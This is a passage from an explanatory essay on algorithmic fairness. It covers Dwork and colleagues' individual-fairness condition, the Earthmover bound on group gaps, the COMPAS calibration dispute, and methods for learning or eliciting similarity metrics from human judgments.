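Dwork and colleagues still reject parity as a general definition of fairness, because a firm can satisfy it while treating individuals terribly. Sometimes the cause is ignorance, as with the firm that hired only finance students. It took half of each group but missed every talented student in the minority. Procaccia and de Raaij give a starker case, in which each group has four applicants, two of them qualified. If a classifier judges everyone correctly in one group and incorrectly in the other, it approves two people from each and achieves perfect parity.

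An employer who wants to keep a minority out could also deliberately interview the group's weakest candidates, then cite their poor performance as a reason not to bother with the group again. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Tal Zarsky told them about a variant that apparently happens in practice, in which auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates but take less care over whether firms invite the best ones. A firm without bad intentions will build up the same misleading record if it picks minority candidates at random and everyone else carefully.

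Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, object that the trick works only on an auditor who counts interviews. An auditor who counted hires would notice that the firm hired nobody from the minority. This objection works for hiring but not for loans, where approval is the final decision. A bank could approve careless borrowers from S and careful ones from T at equal rates, and the later defaults would seem to prove that S is a bad risk.

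Finally, parity between groups doesn't guarantee fair treatment for the individuals in them. An advertiser could show a product to the members of S who are likely to want it and to the members of T who almost certainly don't. Equal shares of both groups would see the advertisement, but nearly everyone who clicked on it would belong to S. Dwork and colleagues describe a more harmful case. Suppose 5 percent of the HIV-positive people in a database have AIDS, and a classifier puts everyone with AIDS in one category along with a random 5 percent of HIV-negative people. Parity holds because the category contains 5 percent of each group. But a company that refuses everyone in that category turns away every person with AIDS and loses only 5 percent of its HIV-negative customers.

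The Lipschitz condition makes the interview trick much harder. If the metric compares candidates correctly, a minority candidate is very close to a majority candidate of equal strength. An employer who invited weak minority candidates and rejected strong ones would have to do the same with majority candidates, and would end up interviewing weak candidates from both groups.

### The largest gap the condition permits

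Treating similar people similarly doesn't always produce parity either. Whether it does depends on how far apart the two groups are under the metric, and Dwork and colleagues measure this with the Earthmover distance. Think of each group as a pile of earth spread over the possible kinds of applicant. The Earthmover distance is the least work it takes to reshape one pile into the other, where work means the share of the pile moved times the distance it travels:

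Earthmover distance = min Σ h(x, y) d(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the share of group S that a plan moves from x to y, and the moves together must turn S into T. The paper's main theorem about groups uses total variation and assumes that no two people are more than 1 apart. Under those conditions, the Earthmover distance equals the largest gap in approval rates that the Lipschitz condition permits.

Suppose applicants have one of three credit levels, and the distance between two people is the difference between their levels.

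| Credit level | Share of S | Share of T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 percent | 20 percent |
| 0.5 | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| 1 | 10 percent | 50 percent |

Moving 40 percent of S from level 0 to level 1 gives S the same distribution as T. The total movement, which is the share moved times the distance, is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. No smaller total is possible, because the average level is 0.25 in S and 0.65 in T, and the total movement must be at least as large as the change in the average.

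If the lender gives each applicant a chance of approval equal to her credit level, it meets the Lipschitz condition, because any two applicants' chances differ by exactly the distance between them. The lender then approves 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 25 percent of S and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 65 percent of T, a gap of 40 percentage points even though it treats similar people similarly.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the gap between groups, and many lenders will stay below it. A lender whose approval chances rose half as steeply with credit would have a gap of 20 points, and one that decided by coin toss would have none. The limit also has to hold for every aim a lender might have, even an odd one. If everyone in S were at level 0.5, and half of T at 0 and half at 1, the groups would have the same average credit. But a lender that profited from people who pay late without defaulting might prefer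 the middle level. It could approve half of S and nobody in T without breaking the condition. That gap of 50 points matches the Earthmover distance between the groups, which is 0.5.

### Why the two numbers are equal

The gap between the approval rates of S and T can't exceed the Earthmover distance. Whenever a plan for turning S into T moves some people from x to y, the Lipschitz condition ensures that the chances of approval at x and y differ by at most d(x, y). Averaged over all the moves, the chances at the starting points give S's approval rate, and the chances at the end points give T's. The gap is therefore no larger than the average distance the plan moves people. This holds for every plan, including the one with the smallest average distance, which is the Earthmover distance.

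The harder part is to show that some classifier reaches the limit. Finding the classifier with the widest gap is another linear program, with a constraint for each pair of people. Every linear program has a dual, which has an unknown for each constraint of the original. Here each unknown is the amount of earth to move from one person to another, and the dual problem is to find the plan with the smallest total of amount times distance. A standard theorem says that a linear program and its dual have the same best value. In the credit example, the lender's rule shows that a gap of 0.4 is possible and the plan shows that no larger gap is, so the rule has the widest possible gap and the plan has the smallest possible total.

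The theorem requires distances of at most 1 because the constraints apply only to differences between chances, so the program could otherwise produce a chance above 100 percent. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the program can lower all the chances equally until the lowest is 0, and the highest will then be at most 1. Without that limit, two groups could be at an Earthmover distance of 3, even though their approval rates can't differ by more than 1. The theorem also needs the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third person is never shorter than the direct distance.

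The same upper limit applies to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as [x+1]'s 66 segments, because their outcomes can be combined into two bundles without changing the bias between the groups. One bundle contains the outcomes that S gets more often than T, and the other contains the rest.

For the version of the condition that compares ratios, Dwork and colleagues proved only that the gap can't exceed the Earthmover distance, and they left the exact limit as an open question. The limit can be far lower than that distance. In the credit example, the ratio version permits a gap of at most about 16 points, with chances of roughly 30, 50 and 70 percent at the three levels.

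### Fair affirmative action

When two groups are close together under the metric, a lender that treats similar people similarly will give them nearly equal results without aiming to. Dwork and colleagues also ask what to do when the groups are far apart, using an example with two advertisements for loans. Suppose there are 1,000 people, 100 in S and 900 in T. The metric, which tracks credit scores, divides them into two tight clusters that are far apart. The low-credit cluster has 90 members of each group. The high-credit cluster has the other 10 members of S and 810 members of T. The lender offers good terms to the high-credit cluster and worse ones to the low-credit cluster.

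The lender shows the better loan to people who are better able to repay, which seems fair. But 90 percent of group S see the worse offer, compared with 10 percent of group T.

Simply adding a requirement of parity would force the lender to ignore credit completely. Let a be the chance of seeing the good offer in the low-credit cluster and b the chance in the high-credit cluster. Members of S see it at a rate of 0.9a + 0.1b, and members of T at 0.1a + 0.9b. The two rates are equal only if a = b.

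Leaving parity out is also dangerous. A lender that wanted to get rid of S could replace the worse offer with a message so hostile that nobody who saw it would come back. It would lose 90 of the 100 members of S but only 90 of the 900 members of T. This would still satisfy the Lipschitz condition, because the lender treats everyone in a cluster the same, the clusters are far apart, and the condition takes no account of how bad an outcome is.

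Dwork and colleagues therefore propose a remedy that enforces parity between the groups. It keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group but relaxes it between them. A program first assigns each member of S a random stand-in from T, with probabilities set so that people are as close as possible to their stand-ins on average. The stand-ins as a whole must have the same makeup as T, and similar members of S must have similar chances of getting each stand-in. The program then solves the lender's usual problem for T alone and treats each member of S as it treats her stand-in. It includes the lender's losses on members of S by adding them to the losses on their stand-ins.

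In the credit example, one best solution gives each person in S at level 0 a stand-in from level 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. People at level 0.5 get a stand-in from level 0.5 one third of the time and from level 1 two thirds of the time, and people at level 1 always get one from level 1. Suppose the lender keeps its old rule for T.

| Credit level | Chance in T | Chance in S before the remedy | Chance in S after it |
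|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 percent | 0 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.5 | 50 percent | 50 percent | 83 percent |
| 1 | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Whole group | 65 percent | 25 percent | 65 percent |

The groups now have equal approval rates, and within S people with better credit still have better chances. But an applicant from T at level 0 has no chance of a loan, while one from S with identical credit has a 50% chance. Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on such breaches. If we find the worst breach between each member of S and anyone in T, then average these over S, the result is at most the average distance between people and their stand-ins. In this example both equal 0.4. The limit applies only to the average, so the breach for a particular person can be larger. For applicants at level 0 it is 0.5.

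There are good reasons to sometimes treat similar people from different groups differently. A lender may know much less about how to compare people across S and T than within either group. Using stand-ins is also safer than enforcing parity and dropping all comparisons between the groups, which would let a hostile firm choose the wrong members of S again. With stand-ins, strong candidates in S tend to be treated like strong candidates in T. Dwork and colleagues suggest that the program could even ignore the lender's preferences about S, for example when the lender has done no market research on the group.

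"Fairness Through Awareness" leaves one large problem unsolved, which is how to find suitable stand-ins for people when several protected groups overlap. A black woman belongs to one group by race and another by sex, and a plan that finds her a suitable stand-in for race may not find one for sex, or the reverse. An American lender would face a more immediate problem, because the remedy openly bases decisions on group membership and the law forbids basing credit decisions on race or sex.

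### Whether to believe the credit records

The remedy gives loans to half of the applicants in S at the lowest credit level. Whether this helps them depends on whether they can repay the loans, and therefore on what their credit level measures.

Friedler and colleagues built their account of fairness around this question. They distinguish the qualities that should decide a case, which they call the construct space, from the data that stand in for them, the observed space. A college might want students with grit, for example, but it can only see their answers to a questionnaire about grit. Random errors in the data affect everyone, but structural bias is a harder problem because it distorts the measurement of one group more than another. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, the American college entrance test, work differently for African American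 students and may not measure their ability properly.

Nobody can observe the construct space, so a fair decision-maker has to make an assumption about it. One assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that the data are nearly accurate. Friedler and colleagues prove that under this assumption, a method that treats people with similar data similarly is fair. The other is "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the qualities that matter, whatever the data show. Under that assumption, methods that give groups equal results avoid discrimination. Each method fails under the other assumption. If the credit levels in the example are accurate, parity means denying loans to better-qualified members of T. If the groups are really alike and the records don't show it, the 40-point gap is entirely a mistake, and a lender that meets the Lipschitz condition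 on those records will repeat it.

Friedler and colleagues classify *Fairness Through Awareness* under "what you see is what you get" because it takes the right metric as given. This is a little harsh, since Dwork's group expected that the metric would usually be society's best approximation and could allow for past disadvantage. But Friedler's group is surely right that the condition is only as good as the assumption behind its metric. They read the Earthmover theorem as covering the case where both assumptions happen to hold and the same decisions can satisfy both kinds of fairness.

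"We're all equal" can also mean two different things. It may be a belief that the groups are the same, or a decision to treat them as the same because any difference comes from things outside people's control, such as bad schools. Friedler and colleagues treat the two as one assumption because the mathematics is identical, but the financial consequences differ. A lender loses nothing by correcting for records that merely understate how reliable people in S are. If hardship has made them less able to repay, however, somebody has to cover the extra defaults, and the borrowers who default suffer too.

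A lender can get some evidence about which it is by comparing repayment rates. If borrowers from S repay more often than borrowers from T with the same credit level, the records understate the creditworthiness of S. This is a test of calibration, the requirement that borrowers with the same score repay at the same rate in each group.

### COMPAS and two ways of counting mistakes

Calibration became famous in 2016 through a dispute about COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that the company Northpointe sold to courts for predicting who would reoffend. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years, counting any score above 4 as higher risk. Among defendants whom police did not rearrest, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white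 defendants as higher risk (the false positive rates). Among those whom police did rearrest, it had rated 28 percent of black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk (the false negative rates). Calibration instead compares the outcomes of people with the same rating. Police rearrested 63 percent of the black defendants rated higher risk and 59 percent of the white defendants with that rating. On this basis, according to ProPublica's reply, Northpointe argued that the test was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both groups.

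Both sides had their main numbers roughly right. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that a mistake in how the journalists had put together their data had raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake also affected the 63 and 59 percent figures, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates.

The two measures conflict because a larger share of the black defendants in the data reoffended. In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second will reoffend. A score flags 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, including 30 reoffenders, so it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people who would not reoffend, or 40 percent. In the second it flags 30 people, including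 18 reoffenders, so it wrongly flags 12 of 70, or 17 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2016 that no score can be equally predictive for two groups and also have equal error rates in both, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score is never wrong.

A lender would have the same problem even if it knew everyone's exact chance of repaying. Procaccia and de Raaij imagine one group whose chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent and another whose chances are spread evenly from 50 to 100. Among people who would have repaid, a bank that lends only to those with a chance of at least 75 percent will refuse 56 percent of the first group and about 42 percent of the second.

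The principle "treat like cases alike" doesn't settle which measure to use, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Two defendants may be alike because they have the same score, or because neither will reoffend. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only one of these statistical measures that fairness requires, because without it the same score would mean different things for different groups. Lily Hu replied in 2025 that everyone belongs to many groups, and that a score that means the same for black and white defendants won't mean the same across every other division unless it is perfect. Her objection is correct, but a score can still be much better calibrated than other scores for the groups that have suffered most from discrimination.

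### Is the conflict only apparent?

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the many researchers who treat the two as competing goals, and look for the best compromise, have misplaced the disagreement. Binns imagines an employer who adjusts a hiring model because it favors men. A man who then doesn't get an interview complains that women with very similar qualifications did. He seems to be appealing to individual fairness against group fairness, but whether he and those women are similar depends on why men had better qualifications on paper. If women faced obstacles that he did not, a woman with the same record may be the stronger candidate.

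On this view, the important choice is between explanations of the gap, and each explanation has a corresponding individual measure and group measure.

| Cause of the gap between groups | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Metric that takes the data as they are | Equal calibration |
| Unjust circumstances | Metric adjusted for disadvantage | Statistical parity |

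Binns applies this to a bank whose records show that men repay more reliably than women. The bank finds that its clerks had been more lenient with men about deadlines, and that more of the women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. If it decides that neither fact should count against women, it can use an adjusted metric or statistical parity, but either way some men will complain that they lost a loan to a less qualified woman. If it finds no such injustice, it can use an unadjusted metric or equal calibration, neither of which is likely to favor a woman over a man with the same record.

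The Earthmover theorem supports Binns. If an adjusted metric brings the two groups close together, the Lipschitz condition forces their results to be nearly equal, and no conflict remains. But the bank's two findings differ. The clerks' leniency made the records wrong, while a single parent's unpredictable expenses may make her more likely to miss a payment next year too. Binns reasonably counts both as unjust, but only correcting the first improves the bank's predictions.

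The argument also doesn't fully answer the complaint of the man who missed his interview. The employer's explanation is about women on average, and the woman who got his place may have had every advantage. Binns replies that individual fairness doesn't treat people as individuals either. It gives the same chances to everyone with the same data, so it also judges people by a group, though a much smaller one. Anyone who insists on judging each case entirely on its own facts is therefore objecting to scoring in general. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025) describes the two kinds of fairness as complementary but measures them separately, so that a lender can see when it has achieved one without the other.

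The conflict between group and individual fairness returns once someone chooses a metric. In *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, Xu and Strohmer (2024) start from predictions that differ between groups and look for the most accurate way to achieve parity. They exclude solutions such as giving everyone the same prediction, which would satisfy both kinds of fairness but be useless. Suppose a college predicts students' grades, equal numbers of men and women apply, and at every rank the women's predictions are 0.4 points higher than the men's. The best adjustment raises every man's prediction by 0.2 and lowers every woman's by 0.2. The median man and the median woman then have the same prediction, but a man and a woman who both started at 3.0 get 3.2 and 2.8.

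The college treated the man and the woman as identical before the adjustment, so the distance between them is zero, and the Lipschitz condition requires equal results. Multiplying the distance by a larger constant doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is zero. Xu and Strohmer prove that this happens whenever the original predictions differ between groups and any prediction could occur in either group. A partial adjustment towards parity also breaks the condition, since it still gives the two applicants different results. Adding random noise with an average of zero doesn't change the gap between their expected results.

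Parity can be compatible with a looser rule, which requires people whose original predictions are within ε of each other to end up within δ. This allows some difference even between people who started out the same. Parity satisfies the rule if the largest adjustment is no more than (δ − ε)/2. The college's largest adjustment is 0.2, so with ε = 0.1, δ must be at least 0.5. That is a weak guarantee for students, since two people with almost equal predictions could end up half a grade point apart. If the college would accept a difference of only 0.3, it could make adjustments of 0.1, which would close half of the gap between men and women.

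All of these results are based on the assumption that a man and a woman with the same predicted grade are equally good. Xu and Strohmer call the alternative relative similarity, which compares people by their rank within their own group. A college that believed the gap in predictions came entirely from unequal schooling could set the distance between the median man and the median woman to zero. The adjustment that broke the condition when people were compared by predicted grade would then satisfy it.

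## Who decides which people are similar

A college that sets the distances between applicants can put every two applicants at distance 1, and the total variation version of the Lipschitz condition then permits any decision, however bigoted. If it sets every distance to 0 instead, it has to give everyone the same chance. The effect of the condition therefore depends almost entirely on who chooses the metric.

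Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the metric is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. It would ideally capture the truth about who is alike for the task, but in practice it would be society's best current approximation, perhaps set by a regulator. They cite the philosopher John Rawls for the tradition of keeping such standards open to public discussion.

"Fairness Through Awareness" also points out that institutions already use metrics, usually without saying so. A credit score is one, and so is a college's formula for combining grades with test scores. The paper's most hopeful example is AALIM, a cardiology project that used heart sounds, scans and doctors' reports to find earlier patients who resembled a new one, so that a physician could see what other physicians had concluded about those patients. In AALIM, experts and software worked out who was similar for a specific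 purpose, though the project did not produce the kind of distance the Lipschitz condition needs.

### Credit scores and past disadvantage

A credit score is a convenient metric because it already exists and lenders trust it. But Dwork and colleagues note that it looks more like a measure of quality than of similarity, since it ranks applicants by how much a lender should want them. A bank that uses its own score as the metric can easily pass the fairness test, whatever the score measures, because any rule under which the chance of approval rises gradually enough with the score satisfies it.

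Suppose banks refused for decades to lend to group S, so its members have thin credit records and score 60 points lower than equally reliable members of group T. A woman from S has 630 points and a man from T has 690, and both have a 95 percent chance of repaying. If distance is the difference in scores divided by 100, they are 0.6 apart. A bank whose approval chances rise steadily from 0 percent at 600 to 100 percent at 700 will approve her 30 percent of the time and him 90 percent of the time. The difference in their approval chances is also 0.6, so the bank satisfies the condition even though it repeats the old discrimination.

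Dwork's group suggests adjusting the metric in such cases. If the bank adds 60 points to the score of everyone in S, the woman and the man are at distance zero and must have the same chance. Distances within S don't change, so a member of S with a better record keeps her advantage over one with a worse record. Some colleges similarly add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students. The reasoning is that the original metric doesn't measure potential that people had no chance to develop, so one of the strongest members of S really resembles one of the strongest members of T.

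The general version is an optimization problem that seeks a new metric as close as possible to the old one while making the Earthmover distance between the groups small. Under the ordinary Lipschitz condition, that distance limits the gap in approval rates, so the result is near-parity. The paper's other remedy keeps the old metric but gives each member of S a stand-in from T, which openly breaks the condition between groups. Adjusting the metric changes who counts as similar, so the condition still appears to hold.

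That makes it easy to hide a political decision inside the metric. The paper describes its method as "agnostic" about whether a metric is correct, and the mathematics would work just as well if the bank subtracted 60 points from S. Comparing repayment rates can show whether 60 points is the right amount to correct an inaccurate score, but it can't show how much allowance to make for people who are less able to repay because of past discrimination.

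### Asking experts to compare people

Dwork and colleagues thought that machine learning could help to measure distances within a group, but that comparing people across groups might require human insight. They imagined paying a panel of experts to state the distances between pairs of people, and asked how few answers would be enough. One thousand people form 499,500 pairs, and few experts could justify saying that two borrowers are 0.37 apart.

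*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) replaces most of these numerical questions with easier ones. Its method relies on a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and can recognize similarity without defining it. The arbiter mostly answers questions such as "Is Ana more like Ben or more like Carla?"

The method first chooses one person as a reference. The arbiter then compares the others to rank them from most to least like the reference, and gives numerical distances from the reference for the first and last people in the list. If the two numbers are close enough, everyone between them gets the same number. If not, the program splits the list in half and does the same with each half. With 1,000 people, this takes roughly 10,000 easy comparisons but only tens of numerical answers.

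Suppose Ben is 0.2 from the reference and Carla is 0.7. By the triangle inequality, they must be at least 0.5 apart, and the method uses 0.5 as their distance. This estimate can be much too low. Two people who are both 0.3 from the reference could be identical or as much as 0.6 apart, but the method sets their distance to zero. Adding more references and keeping the largest estimate for each pair reduces the problem.

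Ilvento prefers underestimates of distance to overestimates because the Lipschitz condition only sets an upper limit on differences in treatment. Under a metric that understates distances, a lender must treat people more alike than the true metric requires, but it can never treat them more differently than the true metric allows. Low estimates can still hurt applicants as well as the lender. In the earlier example of three loan applicants, the best customer's chance of a loan was 40 percent when the metric put her close to the others and 80 percent when it put her farther away.

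The basic method also assumes that the arbiter's answers are consistent and never change, and that multiple arbiters always agree. A relaxed version allows limited errors in the numbers and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, published in May 2026, dropped the numerical questions altogether and allowed for mistakes. They assume that an expert asked whether A is more like B or C will choose C with probability

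e^(d(A,B)²) / (e^(d(A,B)²) + e^(d(A,C)²))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from their match results. If the squared distance is 2 to B and 1 to C, the expert correctly chooses C 73 percent of the time. If B's squared distance is 4, that rises to 95 percent. Under this model, experts make most of their mistakes when the two distances are nearly equal, which is plausible.

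They also assume that the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance. In its simplest form this is a weighted sum:

d(x, y)² = k₁(x₁ − y₁)² + k₂(x₂ − y₂)² + …

Each term compares two people on one feature, and its weight k sets how much that feature counts. If past debts have a weight of 0.04 and postcode has a weight of 0, two applicants whose debts differ by 3 units are √(0.04 × 9) = 0.6 apart wherever they live. The full version can also weight combinations of features, but Olson's group assumes that only a few combinations matter.

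The algorithm first uses the experts' answers to estimate the distance between each pair of people, and turns these distances into a rough set of weights. It then adjusts the weights in small steps, each of which makes the experts' answers more probable. The rough estimate is important because the steps might not reach the right weights quickly from a bad starting point. Olson and colleagues prove that the error in the weights shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, down to a floor proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of people compared.

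The proof requires experts to answer a fixed fraction of all possible questions, and the number of possible questions grows with the cube of the number of people. In one set of experiments with 120 people, the algorithm received answers to about half of the possible questions, or about 840,000 answers. At ten seconds each, a single expert would need more than 2,300 hours. The paper calls such questions feasible to ask, which is true of each question but would not be true of this many.

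No real person answered any of the questions. A computer picked a "true" metric at random and generated answers from the formula above, including for real data on employment, credit-card default and diabetes. The researchers then used SenSeI, the training method described earlier, to make a classifier fair under the estimated metric. Their measure of its unfairness differed by at most 0.6 percent between the estimated and the true metric. So the algorithm can recover a metric when one exists. But the model treats every wrong answer as a random error, with all the experts sharing the same true metric. If half of them think a borrower's family background matters and half think it doesn't, the algorithm will fit a compromise that none of them agrees with.

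### Metrics learned from data

Other researchers have tried to learn the metric from existing data. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) offers two methods for doing this as the first stage in training a fair model. FACE starts with groups of examples that someone has declared comparable, such as sentences that differ only in the name they mention. It finds how members of the same group differ and builds a metric that ignores those differences. EXPLORE starts with pairs that people have labeled comparable or not, and chooses weights that put the members of comparable pairs close together.

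Both methods save a lot of work, since a few labels can produce distances for everyone, but somebody still has to supply those labels. It is easy to declare two sentences comparable when they differ only in a name, but harder to do so for two borrowers when one went bankrupt because of a divorce. Labeling the borrowers requires the kind of judgment the metric was supposed to provide.

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, looked for judgments that people had already made. They used residents' reviews from the website Niche to decide which American neighborhoods were similar in crime and safety, reasoning that many subjective opinions together approximate a social consensus. For the defendants in the COMPAS data, they thought it "virtually impossible" for a human judge to compare black and white people fairly. They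 therefore ranked defendants within each race and matched people of similar rank across races, much as Dwork and her colleagues had suggested comparing the strongest members of each group. The ranks came from the COMPAS score itself, so the method relies on COMPAS to order the members of each race correctly.

When people have judged only some of the pairs, software can predict the rest. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training a model on the known similar pairs and using the result to predict more. The paper states that it makes no assumption about how anyone decided on the original pairs.

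### Judging unfair treatment without a metric

After an umpire penalized Serena Williams for arguing during the 2018 US Open final, the tennis player James Blake tweeted that he had said worse and not been penalized. He could judge the difference in treatment unfair without a general measure of how similar tennis players are. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to argue for collecting such judgments directly.

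In their framework, a person compares two cases and says whether they should get the same treatment, whether one should do at least as well as the other, or whether neither is required. A program then looks for the most accurate classifier that respects these answers. One setting controls how large a difference in chances the program ignores for any pair, and another controls the average violation it allows beyond that. When several people take part, a constraint gets more weight if more of them support it.

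This allows for judgments that a metric can't express, such as that a lender must treat Alice at least as well as Bob. A distance is the same in both directions, so a metric can only require the lender to treat them similarly. The answers also don't have to be consistent with one another in the way distances do. Jung and colleagues prove that a program that can solve ordinary classification problems can also handle these constraints efficiently, and that a classifier that respects them on a large enough sample will mostly respect them on new people.

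Yahav Bechavod, Christopher Jung and Steven Wu went further in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020). In their setting, a lender makes decisions in rounds, and after each round an auditor tries to identify a pair of people the lender treated unfairly, without having to say how similar they are. The researchers proved that a learning program can use these complaints to make both its mistakes and its unfair decisions increasingly rare. A bank could use a review board as the auditor, though the board would have to see customers' files to compare them.

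### How far people agree

All of these methods learn from human judgments, so they work best when people agree. Most of the evidence comes from data on defendants scored by COMPAS, whose records are public.

For *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recruited 29 Americans online who said they had served on a jury. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or finished in under 45 minutes, which left 20. Each participant read short profiles of the same 200 defendants, rated how likely each was to commit another crime within two years, and decided whether to grant bail. Participants earned an extra ten cents for each bail decision that matched what the defendant went on to do and lost ten cents for each that did not. On average, 62.4 percent of their decisions matched.

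| Participant's own estimate of another crime | Average share granted bail | Strictest participant | Most lenient participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | 99.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Neither likely nor unlikely | 84.7% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 0% | 95.6% |
| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 0% | 76.5% |

Former jurors who gave defendants the same risk rating could thus disagree completely about what to do with them. Some of this disagreement may arise because people mean different things by "likely" and "extremely likely". But most of it probably reflects different views about how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail, which a better estimate of the risk would not resolve.

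Wang and colleagues then trained three standard algorithms to learn a Mahalanobis distance, treating defendants as similar if participants had given them similar risk ratings. The learned metrics predicted new ratings only slightly better than a distance that weighs every feature equally, but they were much better at identifying which of two defendants was more like a third. In a further test on COMPAS scores, the learned metric had an error rate 2 to 5 percentage points lower on these comparisons. Wang and colleagues call this a large margin, but the results varied by about 3 to 6 points between repetitions.

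A more basic problem with the design is that participants estimated who would reoffend but were not asked who deserved similar treatment. Someone might think that a 19-year-old and a 40-year-old pose very different risks and still believe that a court should treat them alike. A metric learned from risk ratings would put the two far apart.

Jung and colleagues showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of COMPAS defendants, along with each defendant's age, sex, race and criminal record, and asked whether the two should get the same prediction. The researchers gave the students no guidance on what fairness meant. The students' answers produced 1,432 constraints.

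For some students, the program could remove much of the unfairness they saw with hardly any loss of accuracy. For others, it could do no better than mix its best predictions with random ones. Without constraints, the best model was wrong 32 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Even among students who had each imposed about 16 constraints, the error rate at a moderate level of strictness varied by nearly 8 percentage points. When the program combined everyone's constraints, about a quarter of them accounted for all the loss of accuracy.

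This shows that satisfying some students' ideas of fairness reduced accuracy more than satisfying others', but it does not by itself show that the students disagreed. The description suggests that each student saw a different set of pairs, so some of the variation could come from the pairs. The researchers also warn against drawing conclusions about COMPAS, because the students had no stake in it, and suggest asking prison inmates.

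Shah's *Elicited Adaptation* (November 2026) has the best figures on agreement. For each of 500 pairs of black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants, ten people judged whether a risk assessment should treat the two defendants similarly. Shah measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.55 for the black defendants and 0.51 for the white defendants. This means that any two of the judges agreed, on average, on at least three quarters of the pairs. That is much better than chance, but far from the complete agreement that Ilvento assumes.

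People agreed less about how similarly two defendants should be treated. Shah recruited 30 black respondents to judge black defendants and 30 white respondents to judge white defendants. Each respondent saw 200 pairs of defendants that the study described as similarly situated, along with a model's risk scores for both people, and said whether the difference between the scores was acceptable. Agreement (kappa) was 0.40 among the black respondents and 0.43 among the white respondents.

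From these answers, Shah estimated the largest gap each respondent would reliably accept. The median was 3.5 percentage points among black respondents and 6 among white respondents, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and it would be hard to interpret anyway because the two panels judged different defendants. Respondents varied much more within each panel. The limit ranged from 2 to 10 points for the middle half of black respondents and from 3.5 to 17.8 for the middle half of white respondents. Any single limit that a regulator adopted as "the community's standard" would therefore conflict with the views of many respondents.

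Limits on score gaps can also be easy to evade. When Shah trained a model to respect the panels' limits more strictly, violations among similar pairs fell from 22 to 3 percent and accuracy fell from 68.1 to 67.2 percent. But Shah eliminated every observed violation, with no loss of accuracy, by squeezing all the scores towards 50 percent. A defendant at 90 percent moved to 54 percent, and one at 20 percent moved to 47 percent. A court that detains everyone above 50 percent would make the same decisions as before. Dwork's original condition prevents this kind of evasion as long as it applies to people's chances of outcomes such as detention, and not just to their scores.

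### Acting before people agree

Institutions usually can't wait for a consensus. Most of Shah's paper concerns what is lost by changing scores while the standard is still uncertain. It assumes a fixed list of people and describes a standard as a set of protected pairs with a maximum score gap for each.

Suppose four people have risk scores of 0, 30, 60 and 90. One possible standard limits the gap between the first two scores, and between the last two, to 15 points. Another sets the same limit for the middle two. An institution that knows which standard applies can satisfy it by moving each score in the affected pairs 7.5 points closer to the other. If it has to satisfy both standards, all three gaps must shrink to 15. The range then falls from 90 points to 45, and the lowest and highest scores have to move 22.5 points each, three times as far.

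Shah proves that, for n people, uncertainty can multiply the necessary change by up to n − 1. This worst case requires a long chain of people with very small permitted gaps. If every permitted gap is at least 5 points, the factor can't exceed 19, however many people there are.

Asking people more questions can avoid much of this loss. In one family of examples like the one above, repeated answers about two pairs are enough to identify the right standard with high confidence, however long the list. The institution can then give each protected pair equal scores, which changes the scores by at most twice as much as necessary if the permitted gaps are small. Getting close to the smallest possible change is much harder because the institution has to know the permitted gap precisely. The number of answers it needs grows with the square of the number of people, so doubling the list quadruples the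 answers needed.

These guarantees assume that each answer is independent and that people's willingness to accept a gap falls along a curve whose steepness is already known. The study had real COMPAS respondents but did not use them to test the predicted numbers of questions. The guarantees also do not cover communities that disagree permanently. Shah treats combining their standards as a moral choice that no number of questions can settle.

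### Does the definition assume its own answer?

The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in *What's Fair About Individual Fairness?* (2021) that the principle of treating similar people similarly can't define fairness. One of his reasons is that similar treatment isn't enough for fairness, because an institution can treat everyone equally badly, as a lender does if it refuses every applicant out of spite.

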